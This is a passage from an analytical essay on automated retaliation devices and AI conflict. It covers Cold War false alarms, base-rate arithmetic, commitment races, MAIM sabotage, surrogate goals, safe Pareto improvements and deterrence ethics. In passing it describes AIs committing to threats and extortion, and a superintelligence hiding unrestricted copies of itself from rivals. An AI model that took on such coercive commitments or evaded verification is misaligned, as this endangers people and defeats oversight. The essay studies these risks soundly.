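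The November alarm was the largest. Screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles on their way, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, the latter without him. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded the explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote for President Jimmy Carter. Within a minute, officers at other command posts saw that the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no attack, and in under six minutes they concluded that the alarm was false.

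A faulty 46-cent chip set off the June alarms, but a design mistake made the failure dangerous. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending the other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip changed some zeros to twos. Bomber crews started their engines before officers worked out that the numbers made no sense and that no sensor had detected a launch.

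Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, took a call in the middle of the night saying that 2,200 missiles were coming. He was about a minute from phoning the president when he learned in another call that it was a false alarm. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates this to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980.

Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the June alarms. They reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that officers had held 147 conferences about possible threats to North America in eighteen months, or roughly one every four days. Four led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders, and none reached the final stage, which includes the president. The senators concluded that the country had not been close to nuclear war, because people had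 evaluated the false data correctly at every step.

Brown also put his trust in people, and warned Carter to expect another false alert from some unrelated malfunction. The political scientist Scott Sagan was less reassured, pointing out that officials might have reacted more drastically if the alarm had come during a Soviet missile test or a crisis.

A device that acted on NORAD's processed data would probably have fired in November 1979 and again in June 1980. One that also required confirmation from the satellites and radars would not have fired on those dates. Kahn's computer, which waited for nuclear explosions, would never have fired. The American record is therefore strong evidence against automatic launch on warning, but much weaker evidence against a device that waits for an attack to land.

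### Soviet alarms and a mistaken order

Similar false alarms occurred in the Soviet Union and Russia. On 13 January 1978, a commander showing a radar station to a senior party official ran its computer in training mode without telling his superiors. Podvig recounts that every higher command centre received a warning of a missile attack from China. One of them cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In January 1995, a Norwegian research rocket set off a Russian alarm, most likely because Norway's notice of the launch had not reached the radar's operators.

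In the best-known case, on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched several missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had no visual confirmation and reported the alarm as false. Investigators reportedly found that the software had misread a signal in difficult lighting.

In a post on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), Podvig argues that Petrov probably did not prevent a nuclear war, although popular accounts credit him with doing so. At least three more levels of command would have assessed the alarm. Even if they had all believed it, the leadership would have sent only the preliminary command and then waited for nuclear explosions. Podvig still thinks Petrov made a good decision under stress, and that nobody knows what would have happened if he had confirmed the alarm.

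Orders can be false too. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction automatically sent an order to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces. Only one division obeyed it, and all the others recognised it as a mistake. Valery Yarynich, who recorded the episode, called it a preliminary command, as did Podvig in 2026. But Podvig's earlier paper explains that Yarynich used the term in a different sense, and that this order only raised the forces' alert level.

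The officers' scepticism prevented an unnecessary alert but would have been a serious problem if the order had been genuine. Crews that experience frequent false alarms learn to doubt the next one, which makes accidental war less likely but also makes retaliation less certain.

### The Tornado over Kuwait

In the cases so far, people caught the error. The case study on "dead hands" in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) covers Perimeter and also an error that people did not catch. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. According to the paper, the operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it instead.

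The British inquiry, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), describes a less automatic process in which the computer classified the aircraft as a missile aimed at the battery's radar and the operators then launched. The Tornado's identification system had probably lost power without the aircrew knowing. The computer's criteria for such missiles were very broad, and the battery had poor communications with its headquarters. The army had trained the operators to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

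The Tornado case supports Podvig's point that a person who acts automatically may add little protection. It also shows that a false firing can happen even when the crew follows the rules of engagement.

### Why most alarms are false

Attacks are so rare that even an excellent sensor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose the chance of an attack on any day is 1 in 100,000, and the device detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. In a million days, there would be about 10 attacks, nearly all of them detected, and about 100 false alarms, so only about 9 per cent of alarms would be real. The table shows how this percentage changes if one assumption changes.

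| Change | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| The device detects every attack | 9% |
| False alarms are ten times rarer | 50% |
| A second, independent sensor of the same quality must agree | 99.9% |
| A second sensor must agree, but one false alarm in ten affects both | 50% |
| Attacks are ten times rarer | 1% |

The last row shows that success creates a problem for the owner of a deterrent. If the device makes attacks ten times rarer, its alarms become less trustworthy, because almost all of them are then false.

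An alarm is more likely to be real during a crisis. If the daily chance of attack rises to 1 in 1,000, an alarm is real about 91 per cent of the time, provided that false alarms do not become more common too. Petrov reasoned in this way when he thought that a surprise attack was unlikely, that a real one would involve many more missiles, and that the new satellites were unreliable. A fixed firing rule can take such things into account only if its designer included them.

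The assumed false-alarm rate is low by the standards of 1979. NORAD held four threat assessment conferences in eighteen months, or one every 137 days on average. At that rate, with the same chance of attack, fewer than one alarm in 700 would be real.

The Patriot batteries had the same problem in Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft and only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles for the batteries to engage. The batteries fired on friendly aircraft in two incidents, or about once in 20,000 flights. Those two incidents made up 18 per cent of the batteries' engagements, a figure that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. The Board recommended giving operators more control.

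### Small risks over long periods

Suppose cross-checks and better sensors reduce the chance of a false firing to 1 in 10,000 a year. The chance of at least one false firing is then 0.5 per cent over 50 years, 9.5 per cent over 1,000 years (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) and 63 per cent over 10,000 years. To keep it below 1 per cent for 10,000 years, the yearly chance would have to be about one in a million.

No government plans that far ahead, but a superintelligence might expect to exist for that long. The device is also useful only while there is a rival to deter, but it can misfire for as long as it is armed. A hidden unit that its owner could not recall might outlast the rivalry by centuries.

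Experience cannot show that a device is this safe. Sixty years without a false firing would establish, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the yearly chance of one is below about 5 per cent. The owner would have to rely on calculations to show that the chance is any lower.

### When the device is worth its accidents

On the simplest reckoning, a device is worth having if it prevents more harm than it causes. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack without retaliation does 1 unit of harm and has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year. The expected harm is then 0.01 units a year.

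Suppose the device cuts the chance of attack to 0.1 per cent, but its payload makes the outcome of an attack ten times as bad. The expected harm from attacks is then 0.001 × 10 = 0.01, the same as without the device. Any risk of a false firing therefore makes the device worse than having none.

If the payload makes the outcome only twice as bad, the expected harm from attacks falls to 0.002. A false firing does about as much harm as a firing after an attack if the rival responds with everything it has. On that assumption, the device reduces total expected harm as long as the yearly chance of a false firing is below 0.4 per cent. In general, the yearly chance of a false firing must be below *a*/*k* − *b*, where *a* is the yearly chance of attack without the device, *b* is the chance with it, and *k* is how many times worse the outcome becomes when the device fires.

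| Outcome when the device fires, compared with an attack alone | Highest acceptable chance of a false firing per year |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times as bad, as in the two-move game | 0.81% |
| Twice as bad | 0.40% |
| 5 times as bad | 0.10% |
| 9 times as bad | 0.01% |
| 10 times as bad | 0 |
| 20 times as bad | The device never pays |

Kahn's machine, which would kill 15 to 30 times as many people as a failure of ordinary deterrence, falls at or near the bottom of this table.

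These results depend heavily on how well the device deters. If it only halves the chance of attack and its payload doubles the harm, it breaks even only if it never fires by accident. Comparing the device with no deterrent also overstates its benefit, because an ordinary second strike under someone's control might already cut the chance of attack to 0.2 per cent and would double the harm in the same way. Reducing that chance further to 0.1 per cent justifies at most an extra 0.1 per cent yearly chance of a false firing, a quarter of the earlier allowance.

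### Smaller payloads, delays and abort codes

Each way of making a false firing rarer or less harmful has some cost in credibility.

A smaller payload does less damage each time it fires, but it also gives the rival less to fear. If the harm to the rival in the two-move game falls from 100 to 20, the chance of retaliation needed for deterrence rises from about 9 to 33 per cent, so a device that retaliates half the time is still enough. But against a rival that stands to gain 90, the same reduction raises the threshold from 47 to 82 per cent, and that device no longer deters it. The owner might then make the sensors more sensitive so that retaliation is more certain, which would bring back some of the false firings.

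A delay before firing often has fewer drawbacks. The alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 were found to be false within minutes, and a delay might have exposed the one that led to the deaths of the Tornado's crew. If nine in ten false alarms clear up within a day and real ones do not, an alarm that had a 9 per cent chance of being real has a 50 per cent chance if it hasn't cleared up after a day. Podvig considers the Soviet decision not to launch on warning perhaps the most important reason that false alarms did not lead to disaster.

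Waiting gives the rival time to hunt for the remaining units. Suppose the chance of retaliation falls from 50 to 30 per cent during the delay. A 30 per cent chance still deters a rival whose threshold is 9 per cent, but not one whose threshold is 40 per cent. A well-dispersed device can therefore wait longer than a vulnerable one and still deter. Delay does not correct persistent errors, such as a firing rule that treats the wrong kind of event as an attack.

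An abort code lets the owner stop a false firing, and one that works 95 per cent of the time makes false firings twenty times rarer. But if it works equally well after a real attack, and the rival is sure the owner would use it, the chance of retaliation is at most 5 per cent, which is too low for the two-move game. According to Hammond and colleagues, a commitment may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, so the owner is tempted to remove the control that would prevent an accident.

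An abort code does less damage to credibility if a first strike would probably destroy the owner's ability to send it. Suppose the code works 95 per cent of the time in peacetime but only 10 per cent after an attack. It then prevents most false firings and makes retaliation only a tenth less likely. But a clever rival would spare the owner's transmitters and attack everything else, so that the owner could still abort the retaliation.

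If a device's units can survive a first strike, a long delay is probably the best of the three options, followed by a smaller payload. An abort code is worth adding mainly when the rival's threshold is low, or when a false firing would be so terrible that the owner should accept a weaker deterrent to prevent it.

### Which errors a superintelligence could remove

Many of the historical mistakes look easy for a superintelligence to avoid. It could keep test data away from live systems, notice a failing chip, read every launch notice and compare an alarm with the raw data from each sensor. GAO judged that the failures of November 1979 and June 1980 were preventable even then. GAO later testified that fixing the chip and the testing problems cost more than $16 million.

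GAO was less hopeful about preventing alarms like those of October 1979 and March 1980, which began with real objects that resembled an attack. It thought they could happen again because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions". GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* records that false reports continued after the repairs.

Adding sensors does not fully prevent false firing. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NC3 Is There a Ghost in the Machine* (2018) warns that too much redundancy can make both missed attacks and false alarms more likely, because it produces conflicting reports, complicates data processing and can introduce a common flaw. A superintelligence could handle far more complexity than NORAD's staff, but voting among units would not protect it from an error they all shared.

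Unprecedented events are harder, because even a superintelligence would have no similar attacks to learn from. Horowitz and colleagues noted that rule-based systems often perform poorly in new situations. An essay on The Republic of Agora (2025) says verification in nuclear command aims to prove that an AI system will never falter "under standard operating conditions", which would not include a first strike with weapons nobody has seen before.

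A badly written firing rule can also cause false firing, even when detection works. Suppose a rival's software escapes by accident and spreads through the owner's computers. A superintelligence might work out exactly what happened and still have to decide whether it counts as an attack. If the owner's rule wrongly treats such accidents as attacks, even a machine with perfect sensors would retaliate.

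A third party that would benefit from the ruin of both rivals might also cause a false firing on purpose, by spoofing the sensors into reporting an attack. Past false-alarm rates are a poor guide to this danger, because the third party would look for the false signal most likely to trigger the device.

A superintelligence could also be wrong about how safe its device is. Suppose it calculates that the yearly chance of a false firing is 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the calculation is wrong and the true figure is 1 in 100. The overall chance is then about 1 in 10,000 a year, almost all of it from the possible mistake. In the earlier illustration, that risk would be acceptable for a payload that doubles the harm, but too high for one that makes the outcome ten times as bad.

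## Escalation when both sides automate

Kahn's original machine responds to an attack, and his Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine would also enforce a list of rules on the rival. The United States would write a Soviet or Chinese "Criminal Code" detailing every act the rival must not commit, give a computer everything it needed to be "well-informed" about world affairs, and announce that the computer would blow up the world if it detected a violation. In principle, Americans could then stop worrying about defence.

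Kahn objected that the Soviets would rush to build a machine of their own, and that the two countries would race to publish their codes first. The codes would almost certainly conflict, since each would probably begin by forbidding the other side to build a Doomsday Machine. The second country to complete its machine would therefore violate the first country's code.

### Deterring an attack and extorting concessions

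In *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence*, Kahn (1960) distinguished deterring a direct attack from using strategic threats to deter very provocative acts that fall short of one. For minor aggression, he had in mind limited responses that would make it unprofitable. The Hurry Machine uses the largest possible threat for all three. Its list need not be limited to provocations, since a computer could enforce "do not refuse our terms" as easily as "do not bomb us".

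A rival that obeys a ban on attacking keeps everything it has, but one that obeys a demand for territory loses the territory. If refusing a demand brings retaliation with probability *p*, and the rival would lose *L* in the retaliation, it will give in to any demand for something worth less than *pL*. With a loss of 100 and a 90 per cent chance of retaliation, it would hand over anything worth less than 90. In the two-move game, however, a chance of about 9 per cent is enough to deter an attack. A very reliable device is therefore far stronger than defence requires, and a rival may reasonably worry about what else its owner will use it for.

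A fixed, public rule to fire only in response to attacks would reduce that worry, but it would not settle every case. If two sides claim the same island, each can describe its demand for the island as a ban on attacking its territory.

### Commitment races

Kahn's race to publish is an early example of what Kokotajlo (2019) described more generally in *The "Commitment Races" problem*. He considered agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences, ignoring how the situation came about. Such an agent will threaten another if it expects the other to give in, and will give in to a threat it believes. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control what the others do.

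The standard illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. The payoffs below are from *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), with driver A's payoff first.

| | B dares | B swerves |
|---|---|---|
| A dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| A swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

If A throws its steering wheel out of the window where B can see it, B gets −9 by daring and 1 by swerving, so B swerves and A gets 5. If B had thrown its wheel out first, B would have got the 5. Each driver therefore wants to commit before the other, even if thinking longer would have led to a wiser commitment.

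In a game of chicken, if both drivers throw out their steering wheels before either notices, they crash. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives the example of two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may commit before learning that their demands are incompatible.

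Hurrying makes it more likely that both sides will commit before either can verify the other's commitment. Suppose each side commits at a random moment within 24 hours, and the other needs an hour to verify it. The chance that they commit within an hour of each other is 1 − (23/24)², or about 8 per cent. If fear of coming second makes both commit within the first two hours, the chance rises to 75 per cent, and each side's average payoff falls from about 2 to −6. If both had swerved, each would have received 3.

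Agents with good intentions can also clash. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each commit to punishing bullies but use slightly different formulas for a fair bargain. Each sees bullying in requests that the other considers reasonable, so when they meet years later, their commitments force them into a war.

A superintelligence might anticipate greedy commitments and make them unprofitable. Suppose two agents are dividing 10 units, an equal split is fair, and one commits to demanding 6. If the other accepts with probability slightly below 5/6, the greedy agent averages slightly less than the 5 units it would get by asking for its fair share. This works only if the two agents roughly agree on what is fair. About one in six such demands would also end in conflict, which is tolerable if both sides simply get nothing, but not if a doomsday machine fires.

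No one has settled whether superintelligences would escape such races. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post, originally argued that an agent could avoid the other side's influence by committing before simulating that side. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in that argument, but still thinks the proposed solution might stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from turning into a disaster.

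### Devices that fire only after a first strike

A defender of automated retaliation can reply that purely retaliatory devices don't create a game of chicken. If each side's device fires only after a first strike, both can exist indefinitely without firing. Building one doesn't trigger the other, and neither side loses anything by building second. On this view, the race Kahn described comes from trying to control a rival's behaviour other than a first strike.

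This reply works well for an attack that nobody could mistake, such as a hundred nuclear explosions. It works less well when the two sides classify an event differently. Suppose A sends software into B's network to check that B's device still follows its published rule. B's device treats the intrusion as an attempt to disable it, and fires. A's device detects the incoming payload, correctly classifies it as an attack, and fires too. The devices have started a war that neither owner wanted, even though both followed their rules.

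The owners could try to agree beforehand on what counts as an attack. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider this problem for weapons that unlock only after their owner has been attacked. They point out that each side has a reason to argue for criteria it secretly knows how to fool. They expect agreement to be easier on narrow rules, such as one that disables a weapon inside certain borders, because the weapon then has to determine only its location. For a retaliatory device, though, a narrow rule leaves more kinds of attack unpunished.

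Even when the two devices' rules are compatible, an accident with one can set off the other. If A's device fires falsely, its payload is a real attack on B, so B's device fires as well. A careful owner is therefore still exposed to the mistakes of a careless one. If each device has a 1 in 10,000 chance of firing falsely each year, two owners face a combined risk of about 1 in 5,000 a year. If ten owners had devices that could all set one another off, the risk would be about 1 in 1,000 a year, or 5 per cent over fifty years.

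### Striking before the device is armed

A rival has a reason to attack before a device under construction is ready. The strength of that reason depends on what the rival expects the owner to do once the device is finished. Suppose the owner's existing forces have a 20 per cent chance of retaliating, and the payoffs are those of the two-move game. Attacking now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 to the rival. If the rival expects to be left in peace, it gets 0 by waiting, so it waits. If it expects the owner to use the finished device to extort concessions worth more than 12, it does better to attack at once.

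The owner could finish the device in secret and announce it only when it was armed. A rival would then have less time to strike safely after learning about the device. But a rival that discovers it half-built has good reason to suspect that it is for more than defence.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If a state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. The three think MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. Unlike mutual assured destruction, which threatens retaliation after an attack, MAIM threatens sabotage before a rival achieves dominance.

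| | MAIM | Automated retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| What brings the response | A threatening AI project | A first strike |
| When it comes | Before the rival becomes dominant | After the attack |
| What it achieves | Stops or delays the project | Punishes the attacker |
| Why a rival might believe it | The saboteur still has its independence to protect | Nobody can call the response off |

MAIM largely avoids the problem of the two-move game. A state that sabotages a rival's project may save itself by doing so, so it does not need a machine to make it act.

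*Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that nobody can say clearly what level of AI development should trigger sabotage. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, but the essay considers that dangerously late, since the research might then move too fast for anyone to respond. It also argues that sabotage would delay a project rather than stop it, because developers can return to an earlier saved version of a model. To deter a state that expects to gain world dominance, the saboteur might have to threaten targets unrelated to AI. Attacking those targets might do nothing to stop the project, and the state would again have to judge whether the saboteur would carry out its threat.

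MAIM may also be hard to combine with automated retaliation. If a superintelligence's device treats damage to its data centres as a first strike, sabotage meant to prevent a war would start one. But if the device makes an exception for sabotage, a rival can cripple the superintelligence and claim that it was trying to prevent a war.

### Third parties, small steps and wars that nobody can stop

A third party that wants to ruin both sides can do so more easily when both have devices, because it has to fool only one device, whose payload will then trigger the other. Patell and Guest compare how hard it is to hide a real signal and to fake one. Jamming a coded message may be easier than forging it, but when a system relies on physical sensors such as radar or seismometers, faking an event may be easier than hiding one completely. A device that has to detect attacks by itself is therefore vulnerable,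 since a convincing fake would make it fire. A universal payload would give most third parties a strong reason not to fake an attack, but an aimed payload would not.

A rival can also do damage slowly enough to stay below the trigger. Suppose a device retaliates if its owner loses 10 per cent of its computers within a year, and a rival disables 5 per cent of those remaining each year. After ten years about 40 per cent are gone, and the device has never retaliated. The owner could make the device count all losses since it was built, but fires, floods and ordinary breakdowns would then also bring it closer to retaliating.

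Alternatively, each small loss could carry a small chance of retaliation. If a rival gains 1 unit from a step and would lose 100 from retaliation, a chance above about 1 per cent is enough to deter that step. A device with a 2 per cent chance of firing after each step would therefore deter a deliberate campaign. But if 20 accidents looked like such steps, there would be about a 33 per cent chance that at least one would set off the device. Governments usually answer small provocations with small responses, but a device with only one enormous payload cannot do this.

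Several smaller payloads would solve that problem but create another, because each device registers the other side's retaliation as a new attack. Suppose each device returns 80 per cent of the harm its owner has just suffered. A first blow of 10 brings a reply of 8, then 6.4, and so on, for a total of 50. If each device returns all the harm, the exchange continues until one side runs out of units, and if damaged sensors also overstate the harm by a tenth, each blow is larger than the last.

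Human leaders could call a ceasefire after the first exchange of strikes. The owners of automated devices could build them to recognise a ceasefire, but an attacker that could impose one alone would strike first and then declare peace. Requiring both owners to consent prevents this, but works only if both survive. A fixed limit on the number of retaliatory strikes prevents endless war more reliably, but it would not deter an attacker that could absorb that many.

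### Conditional commitments with disclosure

Some conflicts begin because one side cannot safely prove how strong it is. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example with two countries on the verge of war over territory. Country 1 offers a split without knowing whether Country 2's army is strong. Country 2 could let inspectors in, but they would also find its weak point, which is in one of two places. Without an inspection, Country 1 would not risk guessing which, because a wrong guess would hurt it more than a right one would help. A strong Country 2 therefore refuses inspection, and the two go to war if Country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely enough.

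The proposed solution extends program equilibrium, in which programs read each other before acting:

1. Each country submits a program that controls both its actions and what it discloses.
2. Country 1's program promises a split that reflects Country 2's true strength, and promises to leave the weak point alone.
3. Country 2's program discloses its secrets only if it finds those promises in Country 1's program.
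4. If the promises are missing, Country 2's program discloses nothing and follows a punishment policy.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can sustain a range of outcomes similar in breadth to the one Tennenholtz found for players without secrets. The method might let the owner of a retaliatory device reveal its design to a rival whose program would never use that knowledge to disable it.

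They acknowledge that existing systems lack these abilities. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) adds that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical, and that different parties' commitments may be incompatible. The proof also allows many outcomes and gives no rule for choosing among them, so each party can still race to commit to the one it prefers.

Making a commitment revocable does not necessarily end the race either. Each AI in the earlier example could promise to drop its demand for 60 per cent if it found that the other had made an incompatible one. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that an AI might fear its rival would exploit such a promise by demanding more. The first AI might then keep its own demand unconditional.

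### Surrogate goals

Surrogate goals are meant to reduce the harm done when a threat is carried out. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann wrote about it publicly in 2017.

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Alice fears death threats from Bob. She changes her own values so that she also cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Such spheres do not occur naturally, so the new goal rarely affects her life. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. If she refuses his demands and he carries out this threat, he only makes a harmless metal sphere.

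The method does not stop extortion, because Alice may still pay. It also has to leave threats about as attractive to Bob as they were before. Bob will go back to death threats if the sphere is too expensive to make, and Alice will attract more threats if it is too cheap. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann names private information as a main obstacle to striking this balance, because the two sides rarely know exactly how attractive each kind of threat is to the other.

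Bob must also believe that Alice's values have really changed. Baumann thinks this would be easier for AI systems, which might have the surrogate goal from the start or let others run faithful simulations of them. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents built on language models, and gives the example of an agent that cares about preventing money from being burned.

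A surrogate goal would let an automated retaliation device punish an attacker by destroying something meaningless that the attacker had learned to value. This deters only as long as the attacker keeps the goal. Baumann notes that an agent might want to remove a surrogate goal to escape threats against that goal. An attacker that could remove it just before striking would face no real punishment, so the victim would need proof that the goal was permanent before giving up the device's original payload.

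### Safe Pareto improvements

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the way parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however they would have bargained without it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) illustrates this with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each leaves the decision to a representative, who can send an army to claim the desert or hold back. If both send armies, they fight a devastating war.

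The countries then change their representatives' instructions. Neither representative may raise an army, but each may still claim the desert by sending their country's leader. Each must also treat a clash between the leaders as if it were as bad as the war. The representatives therefore face the same choice as before, but a clash now does no damage.

| Who claims the desert | Payoffs with armies | Real payoffs without armies |
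|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The countries have to expect the representatives to play two games with the same structure in the same way, and never to choose an option that is worse whatever the other side does. They do not have to agree on who deserves the desert or predict what the representatives will do. Each country must also make its instructions depend on the other's. Otherwise one could send an army against an unarmed neighbour, gaining 5 while the neighbour lost 5.

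The Center on Long-Term Risk applies a similar idea to a doomsday device. Two agents are negotiating over the values of a future superintelligence. A demands a 50 per cent share, and B demands 80 per cent and will trigger the device if A refuses. Their original plans lead to the device firing. They can revise those plans so that both make the same demands but, if the demands clash, each proposes that they fight for control without the device. They could also agree to accept the result of a simulated war. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) calls this renegotiation.

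Improvements of this kind can still leave a lot of danger. Sauerberg and Oesterheld add an option to chicken in which B can concede, giving A 8 and B nothing. B would never choose this on its own, but the players can commit to using it and sharing the payoff. Their scheme moves every payoff halfway towards 5, so a clash gives each player −2 instead of −9. To produce the −2, the players draw lots between crashing and both swerving, and they still crash five times in twelve.

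Making conflict less destructive may also encourage both sides to demand more. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects parties to join such an arrangement only if they can tell that it has not raised the other side's demands. The parties may also disagree about which improvement to adopt, which creates another bargaining problem. They have to reach agreement before anyone makes an irreversible commitment, because a sealed device with no stand-down order would fire even if its owner later accepted a better plan.

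### Restraint by the leading power

A leading power could try to reassure weaker powers that fear what it will do with its advantage. Patell and Guest study how the United States might convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, which would give them less reason to start a preventive war.

In their model, the adversary can fight now and lose *c*, or wait and lose a larger amount, *V*, if the leader later turns on it. It loses nothing if it waits and the leader shows restraint. The adversary therefore fights if it thinks the chance of betrayal is above *c*/*V*. If *c* is 40 and *V* is 100, the threshold is 40 per cent. Lowering the adversary's estimate from 50 to 30 per cent would then prevent the war, even though the adversary would still be far from trusting the leader.

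Ordinary promises may not achieve even that. A penalty for breaking a promise restrains an aggressive leader only if it at least equals the leader's gain from dominance, which could be enormous. Spending money to show good faith does not help in the model, because an aggressive leader would spend as much to avoid being attacked before it was ready. The leader's intentions might also change once it had the power to act on them.

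Patell and Guest therefore sketch more drastic measures, which they call speculative:

- **Escrow:** The leader keeps many of its AI chips in another country and uses them remotely. If it breaks its promise, that country can seize or destroy them.
- **Active shields:** The leader builds weapons that can fire only in response to an attack.
- **Automatic degradation:** If the leader strikes first, a mechanism locks or destroys some of its own important assets.

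The leader has an obvious way around each of these arrangements. It might recover the chips by force, though it would have to strike the country holding them at the same time as its main target. It might fake an attack on itself to unlock its shields, or keep other weapons without that restriction. It could also build new AI systems outside the degradation scheme.

An active shield resembles a retaliatory device whose owner cannot change the firing rule. If a rival could verify that rule, it would have less reason to fear extortion or to strike before the device was ready. Automatic degradation is more like automated retaliation that a state builds against itself, and an override for it would pose the same dilemma as an abort code.

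Hidden replacements may be the hardest of these problems with a superintelligence, because it could copy itself, without the restrictions, onto computers its rival did not know about. The rival would have to verify both that the original system was restrained and that no unrestrained copy existed, which could require inspecting every large group of computers the superintelligence might be using.

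## Whether it is wrong to build a device whose firing would be wrong

A device that prevented attacks and never fired by accident might still be wrong to build if it worked by threatening mass murder. Philosophers argued about such threats in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly in relation to nuclear weapons or criminal punishment. Two of them imagined automatic retaliation to test their views.

### Kavka's paradoxes

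Kavka's country, which can prevent an attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, also poses a moral problem. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) assumed that the retaliation would harm innocent people and do about as much harm as the attack, or less, and that the country, once attacked, would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. He called this a Special Deterrent Situation and admitted that few real cases fit it exactly, because bluffing often works.

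Most people accept what Gregory Kavka called the Wrongful Intentions Principle, which holds that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows to be wrong. If a would-be murderer fails only because the victim has a heart attack first, we think he is as bad as a murderer. The principle seems to cover conditional intentions too. A man who has resolved to kill his neighbour at the next insult is not innocent just because no insult comes.

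Kavka set another plausible principle against the Wrongful Intentions Principle. When a terrible and unjust disaster threatens, people should do whatever has the best expected results, provided this carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. Suppose an attack would kill 100 million people and retaliation would kill another 100 million. If intending to retaliate cuts the chance of attack from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, expected deaths fall from 50 million to 2 million. It is then right to form the intention, even though it would be wrong to carry it out. Kavka thought the Wrongful Intentions Principle fails here because it ignores how an intention can affect other people before anyone acts on it.

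This leads to two more paradoxes. The first is that a rational and morally good leader cannot form the intention to retaliate, because such a leader knows there would be conclusive reasons not to act on it, while a vengeful leader could form it easily. The second is that the good leader would have to become a worse person to do the right thing, perhaps through some kind of re-education. Lewis sided with Kavka, and thought that when the stakes are high enough, this puzzle merges with the one about rationality on which he and Gauthier disagreed.

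Kavka's argument does not justify a doomsday machine, because killing everyone does far more harm than the attack would. With about eight billion people alive, a 1 per cent chance of killing them all means 80 million expected deaths, more than the 50 million expected with no deterrent.

### What a machine changes

Kavka noted that a defender can hand over control of retaliation to a vengeful person or a machine. A good leader who builds a machine does not have to become morally worse and can remain unwilling to kill, because the machine will retaliate without any further decision from the leader.

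A machine might also seem to answer the usual moral objection to nuclear deterrence. McMahan (1985), in *Deterrence and Deontology*, sets out that objection in three premises:

1. It would be wrong to use nuclear weapons in the ways that deterrence has to threaten.
2. It is wrong to intend, even conditionally, to do what it would be wrong to do.
3. Credible deterrence requires a conditional intention to use the weapons.

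The owner of an automatic device has a poor defence if he denies the third premise on the grounds that he does not intend to do anything further once the device is armed. Someone who sets a time bomb is still to blame if he is asleep when it explodes. If the killing would be wrong, the owner's wrongful act is arming the device.

McMahan opposed nuclear deterrence but rejected this argument against it. He especially criticized writers who thought the intention to retaliate was wrong because it corrupts the leaders who form it. He replied that the people to worry about are those who would die if deterrence failed. Those people are no safer if a machine spares leaders from having to form the intention.

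### Alexander's satellite

Lawrence Alexander of the University of San Diego imagined a satellite that detects every crime and reads the offender's state of mind. If the offender acted knowingly and without excuse, the satellite disintegrates him, even for deliberately overstaying a parking space. Everyone knows about the satellite, and nobody can stop it. Alexander (1980), in *The Doomsday Machine*, acknowledged that this is not a true doomsday machine, because it kills only the offender. His argument runs roughly as follows:

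1. A burglar with a weak heart phones a householder to say that searching for hidden valuables might kill him. The householder may hide them anyway. Likewise, a castle's owner need not drain the moat for a trespasser who cannot swim.
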